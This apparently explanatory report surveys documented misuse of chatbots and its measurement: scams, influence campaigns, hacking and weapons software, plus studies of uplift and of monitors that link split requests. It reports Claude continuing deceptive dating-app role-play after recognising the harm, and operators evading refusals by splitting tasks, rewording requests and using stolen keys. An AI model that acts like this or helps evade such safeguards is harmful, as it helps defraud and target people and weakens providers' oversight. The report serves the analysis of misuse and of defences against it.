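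OpenAI mentions no refusal at any of these steps. It had already exposed the operation in 2024, and when the operators came back, it banned their new accounts. The videos on their TikTok channel had between 87 and 63,300 views each, and OpenAI saw no sign that they had spread further.

A single operator in Bangladesh automated a similar division of labour. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the operator used a program to request batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image prompts from Claude, all favouring a party that lost power in 2024. Claude doesn't generate images, so the prompts were probably meant for another company's model. Other software turned the material into videos and scheduled them on YouTube. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and produced at least 300 false stories before Anthropic banned the accounts.

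Although this case involved several models, Claude wrote complete false stories that were harmful on their own, so this was at least partly an ordinary failure to refuse. The company behind the image model would probably have seen only requests for pictures.

Work was divided most thoroughly in a network of more than 20 dating apps, which a Chinese studio advertised as fully human. Users paid to keep conversations going. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users. A small model from another company suggested replies for hired workers, and a third model edited the profile pictures. The workers appeared in the same feed as the fake profiles and took the video calls that Claude couldn't, which made the fake profiles look genuine.

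Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. Anthropic says this was because Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the deception wasn't visible within any exchange. That explanation seems too generous, since the instructions told Claude never to disclose that it was automated, and in a few exchanges Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the companies whose models had done the other jobs.

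### Adverts, staff and honest helpers

AI did only some of the work in these operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a scam called Date Bait, which very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men.

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Write adverts for a fake dating agency | ChatGPT |
| Find men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining | Paid adverts on social media |
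| Welcome those who clicked and send them to Telegram | An automated chatbot posing as a receptionist |
| Keep up the flirtation and introduce fake dating sites | Staff using ChatGPT, along with automated messages |
| Press the victim to pay for a series of "tasks" | Staff posing as mentors, with ChatGPT writing and translating |
| Demand a last large payment, then block the victim | Staff, using Telegram and bank transfers or payment apps |

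The early steps need not look criminal, since real dating agencies also advertise and employ receptionists. The scammers revealed far more in their office work, where they had ChatGPT produce daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to extract at the end. Someone asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI banned the accounts. Judging by what the scammers typed, they may have been handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

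Some operations used material that was both harmless and true. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two campaigns that probably originated in China. In one, the operators asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips about data centres driving up electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted these on X with links to genuine news stories. The prices and the public worry about them were real, and the operators deceived readers mainly about who was posting.

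The same operators asked ChatGPT to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, and it refused. When users in the other campaign asked it to design a system for monitoring "key persons" online, it gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. OpenAI banned both groups. Most of the posts it found had attracted little or no attention.

People can also supply a harmless part of an operation without knowing what it is for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives set up in Latin America. The local staff they recruited apparently didn't know about the Russian connection and did their research in good faith. Much of what the centre published seems to have been this original work rather than AI text. The operatives used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents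 aimed mainly at damaging Ukraine's reputation.

According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, in which operatives boasted that news outlets had picked up their stories. OpenAI looked into the claims and found that stories placed in established media seemed to have reached more people than posts from fake accounts.

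Another Russian group used real experts' names to appear credible. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. The Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that none of them had heard of the institute. Much of the academic work on the site also appears to be copied. The group used ChatGPT to write social media posts, but it did not need an AI model to fake its list of experts.

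### Requests that gave little away

Several users divided their work much as the experimenters did. An Iranian operator developing malicious software split the project into web-development jobs that each looked benign. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when the operator spread the work over later, smaller sessions. This supports the experiments with split requests, though Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller sessions for comparison.

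OpenAI had seen the same approach among Russian-speaking criminals in 2025. ChatGPT refused their openly malicious requests, so they asked for pieces of code with legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees falls in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

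In the most serious example, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for weapons. The group hid what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all of them. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

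A procurement manager in Moscow, who needed no technical help, had Claude find suppliers and draft price enquiries and tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic notes that each request seemed mundane by itself. As with Date Bait, the office work revealed the scheme, because the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described it as a way around European trade controls.

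In January 2025, Las Vegas police described a simpler case involving one person and one chatbot. A soldier had shot himself in a rented truck outside a hotel just before the truck's load of fireworks and fuel exploded, leaving several bystanders with minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks laws. Hunters and people organising a fireworks display might ask similar questions. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity. His questions alone don't show whether he needed the answers.

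### After a refusal or a ban

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so OpenAI concluded that the operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

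Investigators searched for a hashtag from the status report and found it on several platforms, attached to cartoons that OpenAI's models don't appear to have made. Elsewhere, the user described operations that ran Chinese open-weight models on their own computers. Such a model may have replaced ChatGPT here, but OpenAI has no direct evidence that it did.

The refusal therefore didn't prevent the attack, though it may have made the plan worse or slower. The social media companies seem to have caused the operators more trouble. The user reported that the companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The posts OpenAI could still find had almost no audience, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four views.

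Other users kept the same model and changed the request. Anthropic describes a user linked to Chinese public security who asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Another user was a Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia. When Claude identified one of its documents as political defamation, the company negotiated milder wording and continued to build its platform.

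A refusal can prevent some harm even if the operation continues. In the Central African Republic, a Russian propagandist wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to stories from anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected the people he wanted to name.

One group ran a platform for life scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform automatically sent biology requests to a competitor's more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this, which the developers had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the developers regained access within days. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and the case equally shows how strongly legitimate users may want to get around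 a filter.

Another researcher, working on bird flu, spent weeks using some of Anthropic's weakest models because filters on the stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help. The filters didn't end the work, but they were useful because they limited the researcher to less capable assistance.

Banning a user doesn't disable what they have already built. A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to write software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, including a component that compiles a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. The finished system uses AI models on the agency's own premises, so when Anthropic banned the consultant, it cut off further engineering help but couldn't stop the surveillance.

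### From separate steps to a whole attack

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which Claude had carried out much of the hacking. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, explain that the operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to freely available security-testing tools, which let Claude carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next. They broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic said in its announcement that the operators had posed as a security firm and divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent.

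Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, counted 30 attack techniques in the campaign. Dozens of users they rated medium risk had about as many. The campaign's operators stood out because their software joined the steps into one operation, so counting separate techniques would have missed what made them dangerous.

The same analysis covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a score from 0 to 100 that adds up the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

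Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work, though they say better detection may have contributed. The trend is harder to interpret because they included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew well enough to classify, and learning more about an account could raise its score. The share above a cut-off can also jump when many scores near it rise only slightly.

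The requests themselves also changed a little, with fewer for building tools and more for work inside networks the users had already entered, which makes a real shift more plausible. Only a minority of accounts did such work, though, and just 54 of the 832 used Claude to move from one system to another within a victim's network.

Hackers used stolen credentials to get round the account rules, as the companies that copied Claude had done. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month using Claude to attack European political parties and media organisations, with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic says the activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and combined the stolen data with earlier leaks to make a site where people could look up members of a political movement by name.

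### Why do the most capable models hardly appear?

Anthropic says that only one case of misuse in its September report, a case of copying, involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, its most capable. Better safeguards are probably part of the reason. The bird flu researcher had to use weaker models, and the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills.

But offenders also had fewer opportunities to misuse these models. Mythos isn't available to the general public. Fable came out during 2026, after several operations had begun, so investigators had less time to find abuse of it. Many jobs didn't require the best model. A scammer who wants flirtatious messages translated can use a cheaper model, and the Bangladeshi operator wanted stories simple enough for "even village people" to understand.

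The statement also covers only the misuse that Anthropic found and chose to describe. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of attempted and successful abuses of each model, relative to how many people used it and for how long. Anthropic doesn't publish those figures. Even if safeguards explain the whole difference, some of the misuse has moved to weaker models or other companies rather than stopped.

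### What the companies can't see

Each company sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own service. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then depends on public material and other organisations. Companies can fill some of the gaps by sharing information. Anthropic found a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about banned users who had returned to ChatGPT. But a company can give such a warning only if it has noticed something itself, which is least likely when every request looks innocent.

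Investigators often rely on what offenders write about themselves, and offenders have reasons to exaggerate. The Russian operatives were reporting to their bosses, and the company behind the Malaysian platform was selling a service. According to the platform's dashboards, the fake accounts had generated millions of views and likes for one official, but Anthropic couldn't verify those figures.

Outside evidence has both supported and corrected OpenAI's reports. The FBI has issued a public warning about another scam in OpenAI's February report, in which fake lawyers offered to recover money for fraud victims. In the Stop News case, OpenAI had put the operation's reach at the third of six levels on a standard scale, largely because the operation seemed to have partnerships with websites based in the UK. A French government agency and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably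 fictional, and OpenAI revised its assessment downward.

The choice of cases introduces another bias. Anthropic states that it reports the most notable and novel activity it has found, and that these cases "aren't typical misuse". Careless offenders are also easier to detect. The scammers used ChatGPT to keep their accounts, the procurement manager described the evasion in writing, and Iranian propagandists told Claude which institutions they worked for. The bookkeeper from the earlier example, who asks only for a letter and some interview practice, is much less likely to appear in a threat report.

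For the same reason, nobody can calculate a rate of abuse from these cases. Suppose the companies find 100 operations in a year. If they catch half of all operations, there are 200 in total, but if they catch one in twenty, there are 2,000. An increase in published cases could mean more abuse, better detection or a longer report.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. Requests to check whether a message is a scam are easy to count because their purpose is clear. A scammer asking for a translation usually doesn't mention the scam, so the estimate probably overstates the ratio.

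Successful refusals are even harder to count. OpenAI only learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead because the same user came back with the status report. If the user had never mentioned the plan to ChatGPT again, OpenAI would have seen only the refused request, whether the user had abandoned the plan or taken it to another model.

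## How much do these tools add to what an attacker could already do?

If ChatGPT refuses to help someone, he can take his plan to another model, hire help or do the work by hand. The refusal achieves little if he gets the same result that way. The same doubt applies to composed outputs. A guarded model may supply several pieces of a fraud that are each harmless on their own, but withholding them would not protect anyone if the fraudster could find equally good ones elsewhere.

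Testing this objection requires estimating the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what search engines, other models, hired labour and existing tools already allow. The estimate depends heavily on what the attacker would use instead. For example, the bookkeeper's uplift of eight percentage points would shrink if he had better alternatives. All the numbers in this table are invented.

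| What he would use instead | Chance of the job without the chatbot | Chance with it | Added by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine and sample letters | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| An open-weight model | 7% | 10% | 3 points |
| Another company's equally good chatbot | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| A hired writer who knows the language | 11% | 11% | 0 points |

The chatbot adds nothing to a single application compared with the hired writer. But if the writer charges $200 per application, the bookkeeper can send five for $1,000 and expect about half a job on average. With a nearly free chatbot, he can send 100 and expect ten jobs.

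In the row with two equally good chatbots, each company can truthfully say that its own product adds no marginal risk, because the bookkeeper would use the other one. But if both companies withheld their help and he had no open-weight model, his chance would fall to 2%, so the companies together are responsible for the whole increase.

### Which baseline do risk assessments use?

Published assessments use different baselines. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk added by AI as a whole, comparing attacks in which AI plays no significant part with attacks in which all the attackers use it fully. OpenAI assessed what releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss would add by comparing it with open and closed models that people could already use.

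*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open-weight releases with existing tools and proprietary models, and finds that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. But including proprietary models can make the comparison misleading. If assessors treat a guarded model's abilities as available whenever someone can bypass its safeguards, one company's weak safeguards make another company's release look harmless.

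A baseline that moves with each release can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Reflection writes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its open-weight model Beam adds no material risk of biological weapons relative to comparable open-weight models. That may well be true. But if each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the last one, and every developer calls that immaterial, ten releases raise it by 20 points.

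Reflection's evidence includes a trial with 20 people who had no science background. Each had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using either Beam or Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi group's mean would have been about 1.1. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros support this for most novices, but no group worked without a model, so the trial couldn't measure what either model added.

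### How far behind are open-weight models?

For an attacker who can run an open-weight model, a guarded model adds only what the open-weight one can't do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists several estimates of that gap in *Open-weight models*. Barry gives Epoch's figure for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured hacking ability, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Raschka (2026) gives the newest general estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which counts the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

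| Source | Date | Ability | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing. AISI's measurements suggest that the gap in hacking narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found through most of 2025. It is also unclear whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than they are overall. The table suggests they are, but CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind overall and four in hacking.

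A lag of a few months can mean a small or a large difference in ability. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026 with two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, the two institutes tested Kimi K3 and found it well below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

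The institutes had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for that comparison. An attacker gains the difference only if he can get the same help from the public version, for instance by splitting his requests. If that works, composed misuse could add a lot, except where the open-weight model is already good enough, as it probably was for much of the translation and propaganda in the documented cases. Open-weight models are now good enough for some serious hacking too. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

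Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even so, some criminals go to great trouble to use guarded models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group tried more than a dozen routes and failed. Stolen access to current models has an established resale market. Some buyers may only want a discount on ordinary use, but the group's persistence suggests that this group expected a better model to be worth the effort.

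### Do attackers gain new abilities, or only speed?

Companies that investigate misuse describe its effects very differently. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that offenders "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive capability from its models. In September 2026, Anthropic titled one section of its threat report "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

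Some of the disagreement is about definitions. OpenAI contrasts speed with new capability, whereas Anthropic counts speed as one of three forms of uplift, along with scale and depth. They also use different baselines, and a technique the security industry already knows can still be new to the person using it. If AI cuts the study and work a lone criminal needs for a break-in from three years to three months, he may attempt one he would never otherwise have started, even though the method is unchanged.

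How much these tools add also depends on the type of harm. OpenAI's statement covers scams and influence operations as well as hacking, while Anthropic's heading refers to hacking, where software can carry out many of the steps itself. In influence operations, writing may never have been the main obstacle. OpenAI observed in February 2026 that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the text. Similarly, targeted adverts appeared to be a key driver of engagement in the Date Bait scam. An operator who already has a popular account and an advertising budget gets cheaper text from a chatbot, but probably not much more reach.

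Models improved at hacking in the eleven months between the two statements, which explains some of the difference. But Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, so the jump in April can't explain its cases. Anthropic had also disclosed a largely automated espionage campaign in November 2025, a month after OpenAI's statement.

The cases only partly support Anthropic's heading. One Chinese-speaking group targeted about fifty organisations and built a system that found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in network equipment in a month. Its two undergraduate members seem to fit the heading only partly, because they were studying at a school of computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. A Russian espionage group in the same report already had the skills, and Anthropic says it mainly gained speed. The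 better evidence comes from extortionists who often didn't understand their victims' systems, but set general goals and let AI agents work out how to reach them.

Anthropic judges that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. That opinion is informed, but nobody ran the same campaign without AI, and Anthropic chose its most notable cases. OpenAI's general statement also lacks a comparison group. Differences in definitions and types of harm could explain most of the disagreement. Measuring how much the date explains would require applying one method to cases from both years.

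### What happened in tests with people?

A few studies have followed AI output through to an effect on a person, or to something a person made. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, used chatbots to write phishing emails and sent them to 108 volunteers from two organisations for older people in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, 268 in all. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link, which took them to a page explaining the study. With so few clicks, the true rate for people like these could plausibly be from about 6% to 18%.

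The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. But a click is only the first step towards losing money. Emails written by Meta's model got 8 clicks out of 91, Grok's got 3 out of 83, and the 73 from DeepSeek and GPT got none. These numbers are too small to rank the models, and the emails used different templates.

The study shows that chatbot-written emails can fool people, but it doesn't measure marginal risk. Heiding and Lermen sent no emails written by humans, so we don't know how the 11% compares with what a scammer would achieve without AI. They got the emails by using jailbreaks and openly malicious requests, but some attackers wouldn't need either, since one of the emails that deceived recipients was an invitation to a charity's free coffee event.

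The laboratory trials have comparison groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

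The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. With so few finishers, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After seeing the low numbers, they therefore made a second estimate that pooled the results of all the tasks. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely helps people modestly, but the trial can't rule out that it slightly hinders them.

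Participants with AI also got further through most of the tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells.

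Work on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. With several AI models available, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. The researchers' statistical model gives a 4.16-fold improvement (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

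The results are consistent with each other if AI helps people find and analyse information much more than it helps them work with their hands. That would also explain a gap between test scores and laboratory results that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out. Before the laboratory trial began, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but access to such models did not clearly increase the amount of work people finished.

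Other explanations are possible. Only ten people did the computer study's written and multiple-choice problems, and all ten worked both with and without AI. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices weren't making full use of them. People with some training might do better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that basic university biology could let users ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

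Earlier trials are inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2024 trial with 100 people found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift in a laboratory test with eight people. In a later trial, which assessed plans rather than finished laboratory work, participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4.

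None of this measures today's models. Participants in the laboratory trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025 and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Better models, or ones connected to laboratory equipment, could help more. But even a large uplift in the laboratory might not raise the danger in proportion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. However, the same forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, about five times the actual share.

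### What does a refusal achieve if people can get round it?

A refusal can make an attacker spend time and money, switch to a worse model, or send more requests that somebody might notice. For direct requests, testers have measured delays of minutes to hours and costs from under $100 to more than $14,000. Both are much lower for many open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers only had to repeat the request a few times.

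Safeguards didn't hinder the novices in the computer study much either. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused. But the study used questions from tests of scientific knowledge, not requests for weapons, so the figure doesn't show that safeguards would be equally weak against someone openly trying to build a weapon.

The laboratory trial gives a rough idea of how much delay a safety classifier might cause. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers, so they compared novices who had fairly unrestricted AI help with novices who had none. Those without AI took about six days longer to grow cells. A classifier that blocked all such help might cause a similar delay, and one that people could get around would probably cause less. The other tasks showed no significant difference in time, although few people finished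 some of them.

For a skill that open-weight models don't yet have, successful safeguards could delay attackers for months. AISI describes the lag of four to seven months as preparation time for defenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers would use such a skill for ten break-ins a month, and that safeguards keep it from them for five months. The safeguards then prevent 50 break-ins, even if attackers use the skill at the full rate afterwards. If defenders also use the five months to fix half of the weaknesses, they prevent another five break-ins a month from then on.

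Not all defenders can react that quickly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which studies AI risk, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A five-month delay may be valuable to a browser maker that ships updates regularly and nearly worthless to a hospital with equipment it replaces every ten years.

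An attacker who switches to a weaker model also has to deal with more errors. The experiments with split requests measured this indirectly, through how often the weaker model failed alone. Errors matter more in laboratory work, where a wrong DNA sequence could waste days, than in fraud, where the attacker can send another email in seconds.

The risk of detection is harder to measure. Neither the phishing study nor the laboratory trials tested whether a provider would have noticed the participants' requests and suspended their accounts. The bookkeeper gives his provider more to notice if he has to reword a question five times, or if he has to spread one job over ten conversations and the provider can connect them.

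## Can a provider recognise a harmful task spread over many requests?

A provider can connect a person's conversations through stateful monitoring, which means judging each request together with earlier ones. This is the main defence against split tasks that a company can add by itself, because it needs only the company's own records, not information about the attacker's other models or accomplices.

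The invented bookkeeper resembles real users. Brown and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on people who used chatbots at each stage of fraudulent job applications, and argue that the provider could recognise the fraud only by looking at many requests together. But even a full history can be ambiguous. Suppose the bookkeeper applies for jobs under five names. His account history would show five careers, which no single conversation would reveal, but an employment adviser with five clients would have a similar history.

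### Judging one user's history

Brown and colleagues first tested whether a filter could recognise harmful requests one at a time. The harmful requests came from the biology questions that guarded models refuse, and the harmless ones from WMDP questions that the same models answer. The researchers split both kinds of question in the same way, so a filter couldn't succeed just by detecting a split question.

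The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard 3, a freely available safety filter from Meta, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised these to 0.89 and 0.76. This test favoured the defender, because one small model had written all the attacks and a real provider doesn't get samples from its next attacker in advance.

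In the user-level test, the trained filter scored every request in a simulated user's history of 10 to 400 requests. The monitor kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests, and a language model read them together to classify the user as malicious or not. Reading the requests together raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The small trained filter's AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a history seems to help mainly when the model can identify what the requests have in common.

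An AUC of 0.86 means that, given one malicious and one harmless user, the monitor ranks the harmless one as more suspicious about one time in seven. The AUC doesn't show how many innocent people a provider would flag. When the monitor caught 90% of the malicious cases, more than 80% of its flags were wrong. Brown and colleagues call this a false-positive rate, a term that normally means the share of harmless users flagged. The 80% figure depends on how common malicious users were in the test, and they are probably much rarer in a real service.

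### Linking requests from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to related requests from different accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. Software then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from all users. If the group accumulates enough suspicious material, or the new request looks suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one. Few requests need this slower step, so about 99% take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

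The researchers hid simulated hacking operations in harmless traffic and compared the two monitors. An operation counted as caught if a monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Operations caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
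| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At a more sensitive setting, the linking monitor caught 85.0% of the operations hidden in the larger traffic and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor had to refuse 9.01% of them to catch as many operations. Linking accounts also stopped attacks about 30% earlier and helped against repeated jailbreak attempts, so a provider would benefit somewhat even if split tasks were uncommon.

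These are clear improvements, but the remaining errors would annoy many customers. If wrongful refusals fell at random, someone with 20 conversations a month would have a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{20} \approx 26\%$$

of meeting at least one. In practice they would probably fall again and again on people whose work resembles hacking. The harmless traffic in the test came mostly from ordinary programming and web tasks, so a service with many security professionals might see more errors than the table suggests.

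A real service probably also has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues report that linking accounts gives a smaller advantage as harmless traffic grows, and conclude that their monitor helps but "does not solve" the problem.

### When does an alarm come in time?

It matters when a monitor raises the alarm, because an agent can't get stolen files back once it has sent them to a criminal. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures this timing. The benchmark, from October, has about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents at work, including split tasks, prompt injections, harmless counterparts and cases where the agent refuses.

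An alarm counts as timely if it falls within what they call the harm window. The window opens at message $E$, where the agent first commits to a harmful step, and closes at message $O$, where it carries out the harmful goal. If the first alarm comes at message $t^*$, it is timely when

$$E \le t^* \le O.$$

In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends off the stolen data at message 68, so an alarm at message 1 would be too early and one at message 71 too late.

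Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups and allowed each to flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts. The table shows how four of them did on split tasks.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | Flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
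| Quotations that a model has extracted from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Across the main set-ups, the share of timely alarms ranged from 14% to 50%, and the set-up with the highest AUC was one of the worst at timing. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, usually at preparatory steps. When the researchers extended the window for a timely alarm to start four messages earlier, the timely share rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

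It is debatable whether an early alarm is a failure. If the conversation is malicious, stopping it early prevents the harm, and the 10% limit already accounts for false alarms in harmless conversations. But an early alarm gives a human reviewer less evidence. If the monitor has reacted only to preparatory steps that honest users also take, the reviewer may reasonably let the conversation continue.

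Even when judging the agent's actions, most monitor models also flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms, but a provider might still want to know about them, since a refused request can be the only sign of what a user is planning.

Set-ups that were good at detecting split tasks weren't always good at detecting other threats. The set-up that judged the intent of the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.52 on prompt injections, close to guessing, while the one that judged the agent's latest action reached 0.985.

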